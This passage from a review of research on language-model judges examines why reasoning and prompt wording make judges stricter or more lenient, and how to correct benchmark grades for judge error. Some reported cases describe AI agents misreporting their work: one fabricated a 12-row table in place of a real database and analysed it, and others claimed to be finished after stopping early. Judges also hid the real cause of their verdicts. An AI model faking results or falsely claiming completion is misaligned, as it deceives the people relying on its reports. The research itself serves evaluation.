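| Criterion (c) | −0.81 | −0.06 |

The judge with ten checks is stricter and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether extra checks make a judge worse depends on what they look for. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in any of ten places and each check covers a different one. One check would then reject only about 9% of wrong answers, while ten would still reject 70%. The extra checks would reject as many correct answers as before, but they would now make the judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

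Programs that check solutions show a pattern that seems to fit. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 tasks, which involved calling tools, acting in simulated environments and fixing code. Every model's programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions (21.1% to 70.2% accepted) than at rejecting invalid ones (79.2% to 96.3% rejected).

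However, the errors were more concentrated than in the example. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. Such checkers also raise the rejection rate for invalid solutions without detecting what is wrong with them. One checker for a bank's customer-service task rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted tools. Another had to find three office items in an order, but its keyword list lacked headphones, so it counted only two and rejected nine valid solutions.

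These cases support the premise that one bad check is enough to reject a correct answer, but they are evidence against the assumption that errors are small and independent. The arithmetic still works if 3% is instead the chance that a check is unjustified. With ten checks, 26% of tasks would have a checker that rejects every valid solution, and the average acceptance rate would still be 74%. Yin and colleagues chose which checkers to examine closely in order to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each fault is. Programs are also more rigid than judges, because a judge can notice an objection and dismiss it as trivial.

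More reasoning did not make the checkers stricter. In one agent framework, when GPT-6 Astra wrote them at high instead of low effort, acceptance of valid solutions rose by 2.8 points and rejection of invalid ones fell by 2.3 points. In another framework, both rates changed by less than a point.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton (2026) found that judges become more lenient when they apply many rules at once. They simplified OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, into 57 rules. Six judges assessed 500 scenarios, once with each rule in a separate call and once with all the rules together. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule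 against regulated advice, but none when given all 57.

Liao and colleagues combined the separate verdicts by counting a violation of any rule as a violation of the whole set, as in the accumulating-checks example. The combined verdict differed from the judge's verdict on the whole set in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with 57 rules.

A small constant difference on each rule would also produce this growth, because it accumulates as the set gets longer, so the growth doesn't prove that judges become more lenient on each rule in longer sets. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation 3% of the time when it sees a rule alone and 1% of the time when it sees the rule in a set. With two rules, it would flag 6% of faultless responses by the separate method and 2% by the joint one. With 57 rules, it would flag 82% and 44%.

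The comparison of individual rules is stronger evidence of a change in leniency. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, nearly always with fewer violations in the full set. Within a single reply, the judges almost always combined their own rule-by-rule verdicts correctly, treating one violation as enough, but they were less likely to find a violation when the rule was part of a long list. A judge's error rate per check may therefore fall as the number of checks grows, which would slow the accumulation of errors. Liao and colleagues had no independent labels for violations, so their experiment cannot show whether the stricter or the more lenient verdicts were right.

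Requiring judges to write a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Listing checks in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge applies each one as it would if given that check alone.

To test for accumulation, an experimenter could vary the number of checks the prompt requires and include some that can't expose any real flaw in the answers. If checks accumulate, even these useless ones should raise the false rejection rate.

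### Presupposed defects

A request for a critique or a repair implies that something is wrong. This could affect even a direct verdict and would explain why GPT-4o rejected far more correct programs when Jin and Chen asked it for a repair.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how much such wording matters. Their judges could inspect an agent's work with tools, for example by running code or querying a database. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error each failed run contained. Brown and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt and counted how many of the remaining error types the judge now marked. The judge marked 46% to 65% of them when told that an expert had found these errors, and 22% to 24% when asked to verify them.

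Outright claims therefore move a judge far more than requests to check. A repair prompt makes no explicit claim, so its effect should be smaller than that of a false report. But the request to check still mentioned that an expert's screening had flagged the errors, so it is a poor model of a neutral request. The error types also had no ground-truth labels, so some of the added marks may have been right.

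The main experiment had correct labels. Four judges assessed runs from five datasets, and a false note in the prompt stated that an expert had reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned.

| Dataset | Correct acceptances overturned by a note claiming failure | Correct rejections overturned by a note claiming success |
|---|---|---|
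| Database tasks (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50% | 18% |
| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28% | 5% |
| Code fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, cues towards failure moved the judges more than cues towards success. One possible reason is that a single defect is enough to fail a piece of work. A judge cued towards failure needs only one debatable point to reject the work, while a judge cued towards success has to dismiss every defect it has found. In one file task, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, but after reading that an expert had failed the run, it called some placements "debatable" and rejected the work. The code fixes may be an exception because they came with passing tests, which Brown and colleagues suggest are harder to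 dismiss.

The asymmetry could also come from where each judge's bar stood before the note. Judge A, the lenient judge in the earlier invented example, accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Making its bar stricter by half a standard deviation would overturn 8% of its correct acceptances, while making it more lenient by the same amount would overturn 33% of its correct rejections. A very strict judge would show the reverse pattern, which appeared on four datasets. Brown and colleagues report each judge's accuracy without the note, but accuracy alone doesn't show how strict a judge was.

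A one-line instruction to ignore earlier verdicts made the judge less likely to abandon a correct verdict because of the note, but also less likely to fix a wrong one. For Sonnet 4.6, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected fell from 30% to 12%.

An experimenter could separate the effect of presupposition from that of reasoning by having the judge give its verdict before writing anything else, under two different prompts. One would ask for a repair if the answer is wrong, and the other for a proof if it is right. If presupposition is the cause, the repair prompt should produce more false rejections than the proof prompt.

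### Solving the problem first

Without a reference answer, a judge that reasons will often solve the problem itself and compare its result with the candidate's. If its own result is wrong, it will reject a correct answer. Suppose that each question has one right answer, that the judge finds it with probability s, and that a mistaken judge reaches the same wrong answer as a mistaken candidate with probability m. If it accepts only answers that match its own, then:

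- false rejection rate = 1 − s
- false acceptance rate = (1 − s) × m

With invented values of s = 0.8 and m = 0.25, the judge would reject 20% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones. On harder questions, with s = 0.4 and the same m, the rates would be 60% and 15%. Solving the question first could therefore make a judge very strict on the questions where it is least reliable.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared judges' verdicts on questions the judges could answer with their verdicts on questions they couldn't. Human annotators labelled 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. The judges reasoned before each verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five runs. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human labels when grading single responses. The last three columns cover only questions the judge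 had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of these four judges agreed much less with the human labels on questions they had got wrong. A human-written reference raised agreement sharply for all four, while the judge's own answer helped little or not at all. These results show that a judge's ability to solve a question affects how accurately it grades, but they don't show whether its errors are lenient or strict. A judge that can't solve a problem might reject a correct answer because it differs from its own, or accept a wrong one because it sounds convincing. All the verdicts also followed reasoning,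 so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement would have fallen less with direct verdicts.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The judges again reasoned before judging. Larger models made fewer false rejections, as the formula predicts if they solve more of the problems. False acceptances fell less consistently. They became more common when the candidate's solutions resembled those the judge would write, which corresponds to a higher m.

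Lu and colleagues also compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with versions given further training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. When judging their own solutions, the trained versions were more lenient, with fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. The base models also had to reason before judging, so this doesn't compare reasoning with direct verdicts, and the training may have changed other abilities too.

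Recording the judge's own answer to each question in a separate call could test these two explanations directly. If the extra false rejections occur because the judge solves the question first, they should be concentrated on questions it answered wrongly, and giving it a verified reference answer should remove most of them. If they occur because checks accumulate, they should also appear on questions the judge can solve.

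### One argument out of many

Reasoning can also make a verdict more random. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. An evaluator who reads this probability and accepts anything above 0.5 will accept the answer every time. But if the judge reasons first and concludes "correct" in only seven of ten runs, it rejects the answer in the other three. Each run can look certain because of the sharpening that Wang and colleagues found in judges' scores, so the judge's uncertainty is visible only when runs are compared.

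How this changes the error rates depends on the judge's usual verdicts. In an invented example, a judge gives every correct answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, half the wrong answers 0.7, and the other half 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it accepts all the correct answers and half the wrong ones. If it instead reasons once and reaches "correct" with these probabilities, its false rejection rate rises from 0% to 10% and its false acceptance rate falls from 50% to 45%, so this lenient judge becomes slightly stricter. If all the wrong answers had a probability of 0.2, the false acceptance rate would rise from 0% to 20%, and the judge would make more errors of both kinds.

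Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces the effect. An answer with a 0.7 chance of acceptance fails in 30% of single runs, but in only 16% of majority votes over five runs and 5% over fifteen. If false rejections persist under a majority vote over many runs, sampling isn't the cause. The experimenter should sample the direct verdicts too, since a direct judge that outputs "correct" with probability 0.7 would also reject the answer in 30% of runs.

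Rerunning a judge also gives an upper limit on how many verdicts sampling could change, because a verdict differs from the judge's usual one no more often than two runs disagree with each other. In *OSReward*, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed between runs, so sampling could account for at most about that share. Unless GPT-4o was far less stable as a judge of code, sampling can't explain the 47-point rise in its false rejection rate that Jin and Chen found on HumanEval.

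### What pulls a reasoning judge towards acceptance

A judge usually reads the candidate's argument before it writes its own. If it then retraces the candidate's steps, it may repeat the same mistake, as GPT-4 did when it endorsed a wrong total for the price of some books. Retracing should therefore make the judge reject fewer correct answers and accept more wrong ones. One way to test for this effect is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the candidate's answer. If the candidate's argument had misled the judge, it should then accept fewer wrong answers.

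A judge may also start from the final answer and look for evidence that supports it. *OSReward*'s judges often accepted runs in which the agent claimed to be finished but had stopped too early. Brown and colleagues describe a similar error in a task to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees. The agent had made up a 12-row table and analysed that instead. When the judge was given no note about the work, it queried the real tables, discovered the problem and gave the work 25% for completeness. When given a note saying that an expert had found the work complete, it examined only the 12-row table and gave 95%. It noted that the data looked like a sample but treated this as a minor concern.

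An experimenter could separate this search for support from the influence of the candidate's argument by showing the judge only the final answer. Any remaining rise in false acceptances couldn't come from following the candidate's steps. If the search for support is the cause, requiring the judge to look for evidence against the answer before giving a verdict should reduce false acceptances, although that instruction may itself imply that the answer is flawed.

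Reasoning can push a judge towards strictness and leniency at the same time, so a small average change doesn't mean that reasoning has no effect. In the GPT-6 Astra experiment, higher effort hardly changed the overall scores in either framework. But on tool-calling tasks in one framework, the checkers accepted 63 more valid solutions and newly rejected none. They also accepted 128 more invalid solutions and newly rejected only three. Higher effort improved the overall score on code tasks in both frameworks and lowered it on tasks in simulated environments.

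### Why the judge's own reasons are weak evidence

A judge's written reasoning may not show which mechanism is at work, because it can leave out what changed the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers or two stories, using 100 pairs from each of two datasets. They added irrelevant labels, such as one dating the first response to 1950 and the second to 2025, and then swapped them.

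On explanations of everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72% of pairs when it was labeled with the recent date and in 42% when it was labeled with the old one. The texts were identical, so the labels caused the 30-point shift. For Gemini, the shift was 16 points. GPT-4o also chose the first response 18 points more often when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source than when those labels were reversed. The judges never mentioned the labels in their written justifications, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

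The prompt in that experiment asked for the choice before the reason, so the result gives the most reason to doubt explanations that follow a verdict. The reasons Jin and Chen collected for rejected programs also followed the verdict, so they may not show why the judges rejected the programs.

Reasoning written before a verdict can influence the verdict without fully explaining it. Brown and colleagues used three models to compare judges' reasoning with and without the false expert note. For the two Claude judges, they classified 67% to 75% of the harmful changes as cases where the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed its verdict to match the note. In a database task, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had been copied but failed the run, explaining in its reasoning that it would "defer to the expert's judgment."

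In other cases, the judge gave a different reason. One task required three distinct, non-empty text-editing macros, and the agent had supplied them. The judge that had read the note marked the work down because two macros were not "meaningful", which the task didn't require. Comparing this verdict with the one the same judge gave without the note shows that the note was responsible, though someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that the judge had just added an unnecessary check.

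An experimenter can test whether a written reason affects a judge's verdict by changing the reason. For example, if the judge objects to an answer, the experimenter can delete the objection and have the judge continue from that point many times. If the rejection rate stays the same, the objection did not cause the rejection.

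## When the judge sees the candidate's reasoning

Showing a judge the candidate's reasoning changes the evidence available to the judge, whereas the judge's own reasoning changes how it reaches a verdict. Researchers call both "chain of thought", so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other. For example, if judges accept more wrong answers when they see the candidate's reasoning, that doesn't mean judges should stop reasoning themselves. An evaluator can usually hide the candidate's reasoning from the judge, except in proof grading, where candidates earn marks for their steps.

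### Factual questions and mathematics

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) collected answers from four models that reason before they answer. They had a range of judges assess the answers, once with only the question and answer, and once with the full reasoning chain as well. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. The judges had no reference answer and gave direct verdicts, replying "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts.

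The table shows results on Natural Questions for answers written by Qwen3-8B, 23% of which were correct. Each cell gives the percentage without the reasoning chain, then with it. The error rates are the usual ones, calculated from Tu and colleagues' figures, which give errors as shares of all answers.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 58 → 33 |
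| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 54 → 41 |
| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 74 → 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 63 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 76 → 84 |

The weaker judges became more lenient, and the three stronger ones became stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a reasoning chain as evidence and find errors in it. But Claude's accuracy rose only because few of the answers were correct. Its discrimination (d') fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.6, while its criterion (c) rose from −0.4 to 0.6. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1's d' hardly changed (1.5 to 1.4), so most of its gain in accuracy also came from being stricter on a set of mostly wrong answers.

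Results on a balanced set of 140 MATH-500 answers support this reading. Five of the six judges tested on it, including all three strong ones, were less accurate when they saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct, a more lenient judge could score as more accurate. When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95%, although its false acceptance rate also rose, from 40% to 87%.

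Strong judges accepted many more wrong answers when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. On Natural Questions, seeing DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains with its answers raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87% and Claude's from 12% to 63%. Claude's false rejection rate also rose, from 8% to 22%, so the reasoning made it worse at judging both right and wrong answers.

Claude's results need some caution because, without seeing any reasoning, it rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers but 64% of Qwen3-14B's. The two sets of answers differ, but that doesn't obviously explain such a large gap in strictness.

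Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning chains to find out which features mattered. To make a chain less fluent, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. In this test, 45% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The table shows the percentage of all answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Irrelevant statements at the start | Irrelevant statements at the end |
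|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 61 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 18 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

These insertions made some judges reject many correct answers. Since 45% of the answers were correct and GPT-4o accepted only 18% of all answers, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones.

Replacing some or all of the statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further. With the statements at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 48% to 59% of answers, and GPT-4o accepted 8% to 23%. Acceptance did not fall steadily as the number of false statements grew.

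### Plausible explanations of images

In the study of image questions described earlier, Cai and colleagues found a more uniform shift towards leniency across their 14 judges. The explanations were short texts supporting the candidate answer, and they included ordinary justifications, step-by-step reasoning and deliberately persuasive arguments. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29% to 30% with one. The share of correct answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%.

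The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, depending on the type of explanation. Discrimination rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is within the margin of error. The explanations therefore made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether correct or wrong, but did not clearly change how well they told the two apart.

Two controls suggest that the content of an explanation matters more than its presence. When Cai and colleagues attached generic text about examining the image carefully, c rose slightly, by 0.08. When they attached reasoning from a different question, c rose by 0.95 and the false rejection rate reached 54%. Judges became more lenient only when the text gave specific support for the answer they were judging.

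Ordinary justifications had about the same effect as the persuasive texts, and texts with more persuasive rhetoric did not mislead judges more. A judge even accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation was empty.

When the judges saw an explanation, the open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell the most, by about 20 points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers.

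### Accounts of checking

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues tested two opposite predictions about the restaurant recommendations described earlier. A detailed account of an assistant's checking might make judges gullible, so that they miss more errors, or suspicious, because it gives them more claims to verify. They also predicted that badly labelled evidence would cause some of the suspicion, that some would remain after they fixed the labels, and that judges would differ.

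Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The judge saw the candidate restaurants and excerpts from customer reviews. When a recommendation was wrong, it broke one requirement, and a review revealing this was always among the excerpts. The assistant's account had four levels:

1. No account.
2. A four-step summary.
3. A walk through each requirement, stating that the restaurant met it.
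4. The same walk-through with an added claim to have rechecked one requirement. For wrong recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant broke.

In half the trials, each review excerpt named the restaurant it described. In the other half, the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint was about because the excerpts didn't name it. The table shows false rejection rates in per cent, first with no account and then with the fourth level.

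| Judge | Reviews without names | Reviews with names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 → 96 | 25 → 65 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53 → 75 | 26 → 54 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37 → 58 | 5 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 → 30 | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 → 37 | little change |

Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign for the criterion, c. Under the convention used here, Qwen3-Next-80B's c rose from 1.29 to 2.05 when the reviews had no names, and Gemma 3-27B's rose from 0.61 to 1.29. At the fourth level, adding the names lowered c to 1.38 for Qwen and 0.93 for Gemma.

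The results support the prediction of suspicion, not gullibility, at least when the evidence of an error is easy to see. Across all five judges, each extra level of detail multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44. Most of the increase came at the level where the account first covered the requirements one by one. The fourth level was longer but raised the odds almost no further, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

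Naming the restaurants cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. The names lowered false rejections at every level but did not reduce the rise from the first level to the fourth. For Gemma 3-27B, the rise was 21 points without names and 25 with them. Missing names made the judges stricter in general, and the detailed accounts made three of them stricter still. These results count against Chen and colleagues' inference that unlabelled evidence causes a substantial part of the shift towards rejection.

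The judges' stated reasons point to two problems. Without names, the reason given in about 60% of false rejections was the difficulty of matching reviews to restaurants, which is a fair objection. With names, that reason disappeared. In about half the remaining false rejections, the judge treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

### What could reconcile the results

The strength of the judge alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In the studies of factual questions and images, weaker judges mostly became more lenient. In the restaurant study, the three open models became stricter, while the two Claude models changed little. Gemma 3-27B's c fell by 0.39 to 0.55 with plausible explanations of images, but rose by 0.68 with the most detailed account of checking when the reviews had no names.

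A more promising explanation is that the effect depends on whether the judge can check the reasoning. A weak judge that doesn't know the answer to a factual question has little to test a reasoning chain against, so a coherent chain can persuade it. In the restaurant study, judges could read the reviews, and the prompt instructed them to verify claims against the reviews. A detailed account gave them more claims to check, and some judges treated unconfirmed claims as false.

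Usable evidence helps judges. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), access to the source text raised three judges' F1 scores from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its objections that are right. But a judge that can check an answer can still be misled by a plausible explanation. Cai and colleagues wrote wrong answers to easy questions, and the judges could answer 93% of those questions correctly themselves. With persuasive explanations, the share of these wrong answers that the judges rejected still fell from 84% to about 77%, a smaller drop than on the main set.

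A judge can also miss a gap it could have found. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical proofs, one step left out the rule it needed to reach its conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to judges filling in missing premises, which would make a nearly complete argument look sound.

Judges may become more lenient when the text gives specific reasons that fit the answer, and stricter when it makes claims they can't connect to the evidence. The image explanations described details that seemed to support the answer, whereas the accounts in the restaurant study mostly asserted that a requirement was met without quoting any evidence. This possibility would also fit the rise in rejections when a chain contained irrelevant statements or belonged to another question. Whether the reasoning argues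 for the answer or only lists steps might also matter, but that alone doesn't distinguish the studies, because the restaurant accounts also argued for the recommendation.

No one has tested this hypothesis directly. An experimenter could keep the restaurant tasks and replace the bare claims of checking with explanations that cite particular reviews. If the hypothesis is right, the false rejection rate should fall even though the text still argues for the same recommendation.

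### When the judge also reasons

Of the three main studies, only the one by Cai and colleagues varies both whether the judge sees the candidate's reasoning and whether the judge reasons before its verdict. Six open models judged the same answers with and without an explanation, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows their average ratings with ordinary justifications, on a scale from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 100 (definitely correct).

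| Judge's procedure | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer with explanation | Correct answer alone | Correct answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 55.5 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning first | 61.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

Explanations still raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points when the judges reasoned, compared with 14.1 points when they didn't. Judges that reasoned also rated wrong answers with explanations higher than judges that didn't, because reasoning raised their ratings of wrong answers even without explanations.

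This experiment also compares direct and reasoned verdicts on both correct and wrong answers, which the main experiments on strictness did not do. When the answers had no explanation attached, reasoning raised the ratings of both by about 6 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged, so these judges became more lenient when they reasoned. However, these figures are average ratings, not error rates. On a scale from 0 to 3, reasoning raised the ratings of wrong answers by less than 3 points and hardly changed those of correct ones.

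Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3 models judge their own answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers. When it judged them in a separate call, it accepted 61.7% if it could see the reasoning and 53.7% if it couldn't. Having just written the reasoning therefore had about the same effect as reading it, though the model had written it to answer the question rather than to check the answer.

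No crossed experiment has tested the strongest judges. Cai and colleagues ran each proprietary model at its lowest available reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did some reasoning at that setting and GPT-5.6 Luna did none, but both resisted the explanations on the main set.

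## What a stricter judge does to grades, and how to correct for it

A stricter judge gives a system a lower grade, but how much lower depends on how good the system is. Correct answers add to the measured pass rate when the judge accepts them, and so do wrong answers. If the true pass rate is θ, correct answers contribute θ × (share of correct answers accepted) and wrong answers contribute (1 − θ) × (false acceptance rate). Adding the two and collecting the terms in θ gives:

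measured pass rate = false acceptance rate + (share of correct answers accepted − false acceptance rate) × true pass rate

In the running example, 70% of the answers are correct. Judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so it reports 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 78.5%. Judge B accepts 85% and 15%, so it reports 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 64.0%. Solving the equation for the true pass rate reverses the calculation:

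true pass rate = (measured pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − false acceptance rate)

The corrected grade is (0.785 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.70 for Judge A and (0.640 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 = 0.70 for Judge B. Both equal the true rate. The denominator is Youden's J.

A stricter judge can give a more accurate grade, depending on how often the system being graded is right. For a system that is right 90% of the time, Judge A reports 89.5% and the stricter Judge B reports 78%. For a system that is right 40% of the time, Judge A reports 62% and Judge B reports 43%, which is much closer to the true rate.

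Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

### How many answers to audit

The correction needs both of the judge's error rates, which evaluators estimate by having people label a sample of answers. The sample adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

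[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the measured pass rate on n test answers, a is the false acceptance rate estimated from m₀ wrong answers, and r is the false rejection rate estimated from m₁ correct ones. Because the formula divides by J², a judge that poorly separates correct answers from wrong ones needs a much larger audit.

Suppose the evaluators audit 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the running example. The corrected rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for either judge. That is larger than the bias the correction removes, which was 8.5 points for Judge A and 6 for Judge B. Ignoring the judge and having people grade 200 randomly chosen answers would give a margin of only 6.4 points. With 1,000 audited answers of each kind, Judge B's margin would fall to about 5 points.

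So for a single system, the correction may be worse than a plain human count. It is more useful when the judge is very accurate or when one audit can be used for many systems. Lee and colleagues also reduce the labelling needed by starting with a small pilot, such as ten correct and ten wrong answers, and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For Judge B, that means auditing more correct answers than wrong ones.

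Very small audits can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. On the film dataset MovieLens, the audit contained only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The people labelling the items could also see the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it, so auditors should label answers without seeing the verdict.

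A judge that reports no faults is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that looked for faults in the work of transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of the known fault types. In one batch it reported none. The formula then gives zero or less, whatever the judge's recall, so only independent human labels can distinguish a clean batch from one full of faults that the judge can't recognise.

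### How a ranking can reverse

Reusing one audit for several systems assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. In an invented example, System X is better than System Y but writes its answers in an unusual notation, so the judge rejects more of its correct answers.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
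| Wrong answers accepted | 15% | 15% |
| Measured pass rate | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Corrected with Y's error rates | 60% | 65% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 70% | 65% |

The raw scores put Y ahead by 3.5 points, although X is actually 5 points better. Applying Y's error rates to both systems widens Y's false lead to 5 points. The order is right only when each system's score is corrected with its own error rates. If a reasoning setting makes the judge reject one style of answer more often, it could therefore change the ranking as well as the level of the grades.

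*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a reversal on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions on many subjects. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives J for each pair of judge and answering model.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
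| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both Gemma 4 and Mistral Large were far worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. A judge's preference for its own model family can't fully explain this, since Mistral Large is from a different family. Correcting the scores with shared error rates confidently put the worse model ahead in one biology comparison. Uncorrected scores can also mislead. In mathematics, Mistral Large's verdicts put the slightly weaker of two models 4.6 points ahead, though the two were only 0.3 points apart.

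Correction can make a comparison worse. Fiedler simulated two systems whose true scores differed by 5 points. When the judge's J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, applying the same correction to both gave a larger bias than the raw scores had, and the corrected confidence intervals missed the true difference more often. This happens because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two systems.

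Fiedler recommends checking J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, before trusting a shared correction. A difference near zero isn't enough to justify one, because J doesn't measure leniency. The check also requires audited answers from every system, which reduces the saving.

PPI++, an estimator that Fiedler found more stable in the simulations, avoids the shared assumption. It starts from the share of a system's audited answers that people marked correct. It then adjusts this share by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the full test and its pass rate on the audited answers. The fraction is small when the judge is poor, so the result stays close to the share that people marked correct.

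Sometimes nobody has checked that the error rates measured in an audit also hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether points from different reviews were similar. In an audit of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, although the audit contained none of those. If GPT-5.4 called a hypothetical 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, and it would depend heavily on the three wrong matches in the audit.

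### Comparing new scores with old ones

Changing judges can make a better system look worse. Suppose last year's system was right 70% of the time and Judge A scored it at 78.5%. This year's system is right 78% of the time, but Judge B scores it at 69.6%. The score falls by about 9 points even though accuracy rose by 8.

The gap between two judges' grades varies with the accuracy of the system being graded, so subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct for it. Judge A's grade is 11.5 points above Judge B's for a system that is right 90% of the time, but 19 points above it for one that is right 40% of the time. The safest solution is to keep the old answers and have the new judge grade them. If the old answers are lost, evaluators need both judges' error rates on answers like the ones each judge graded.

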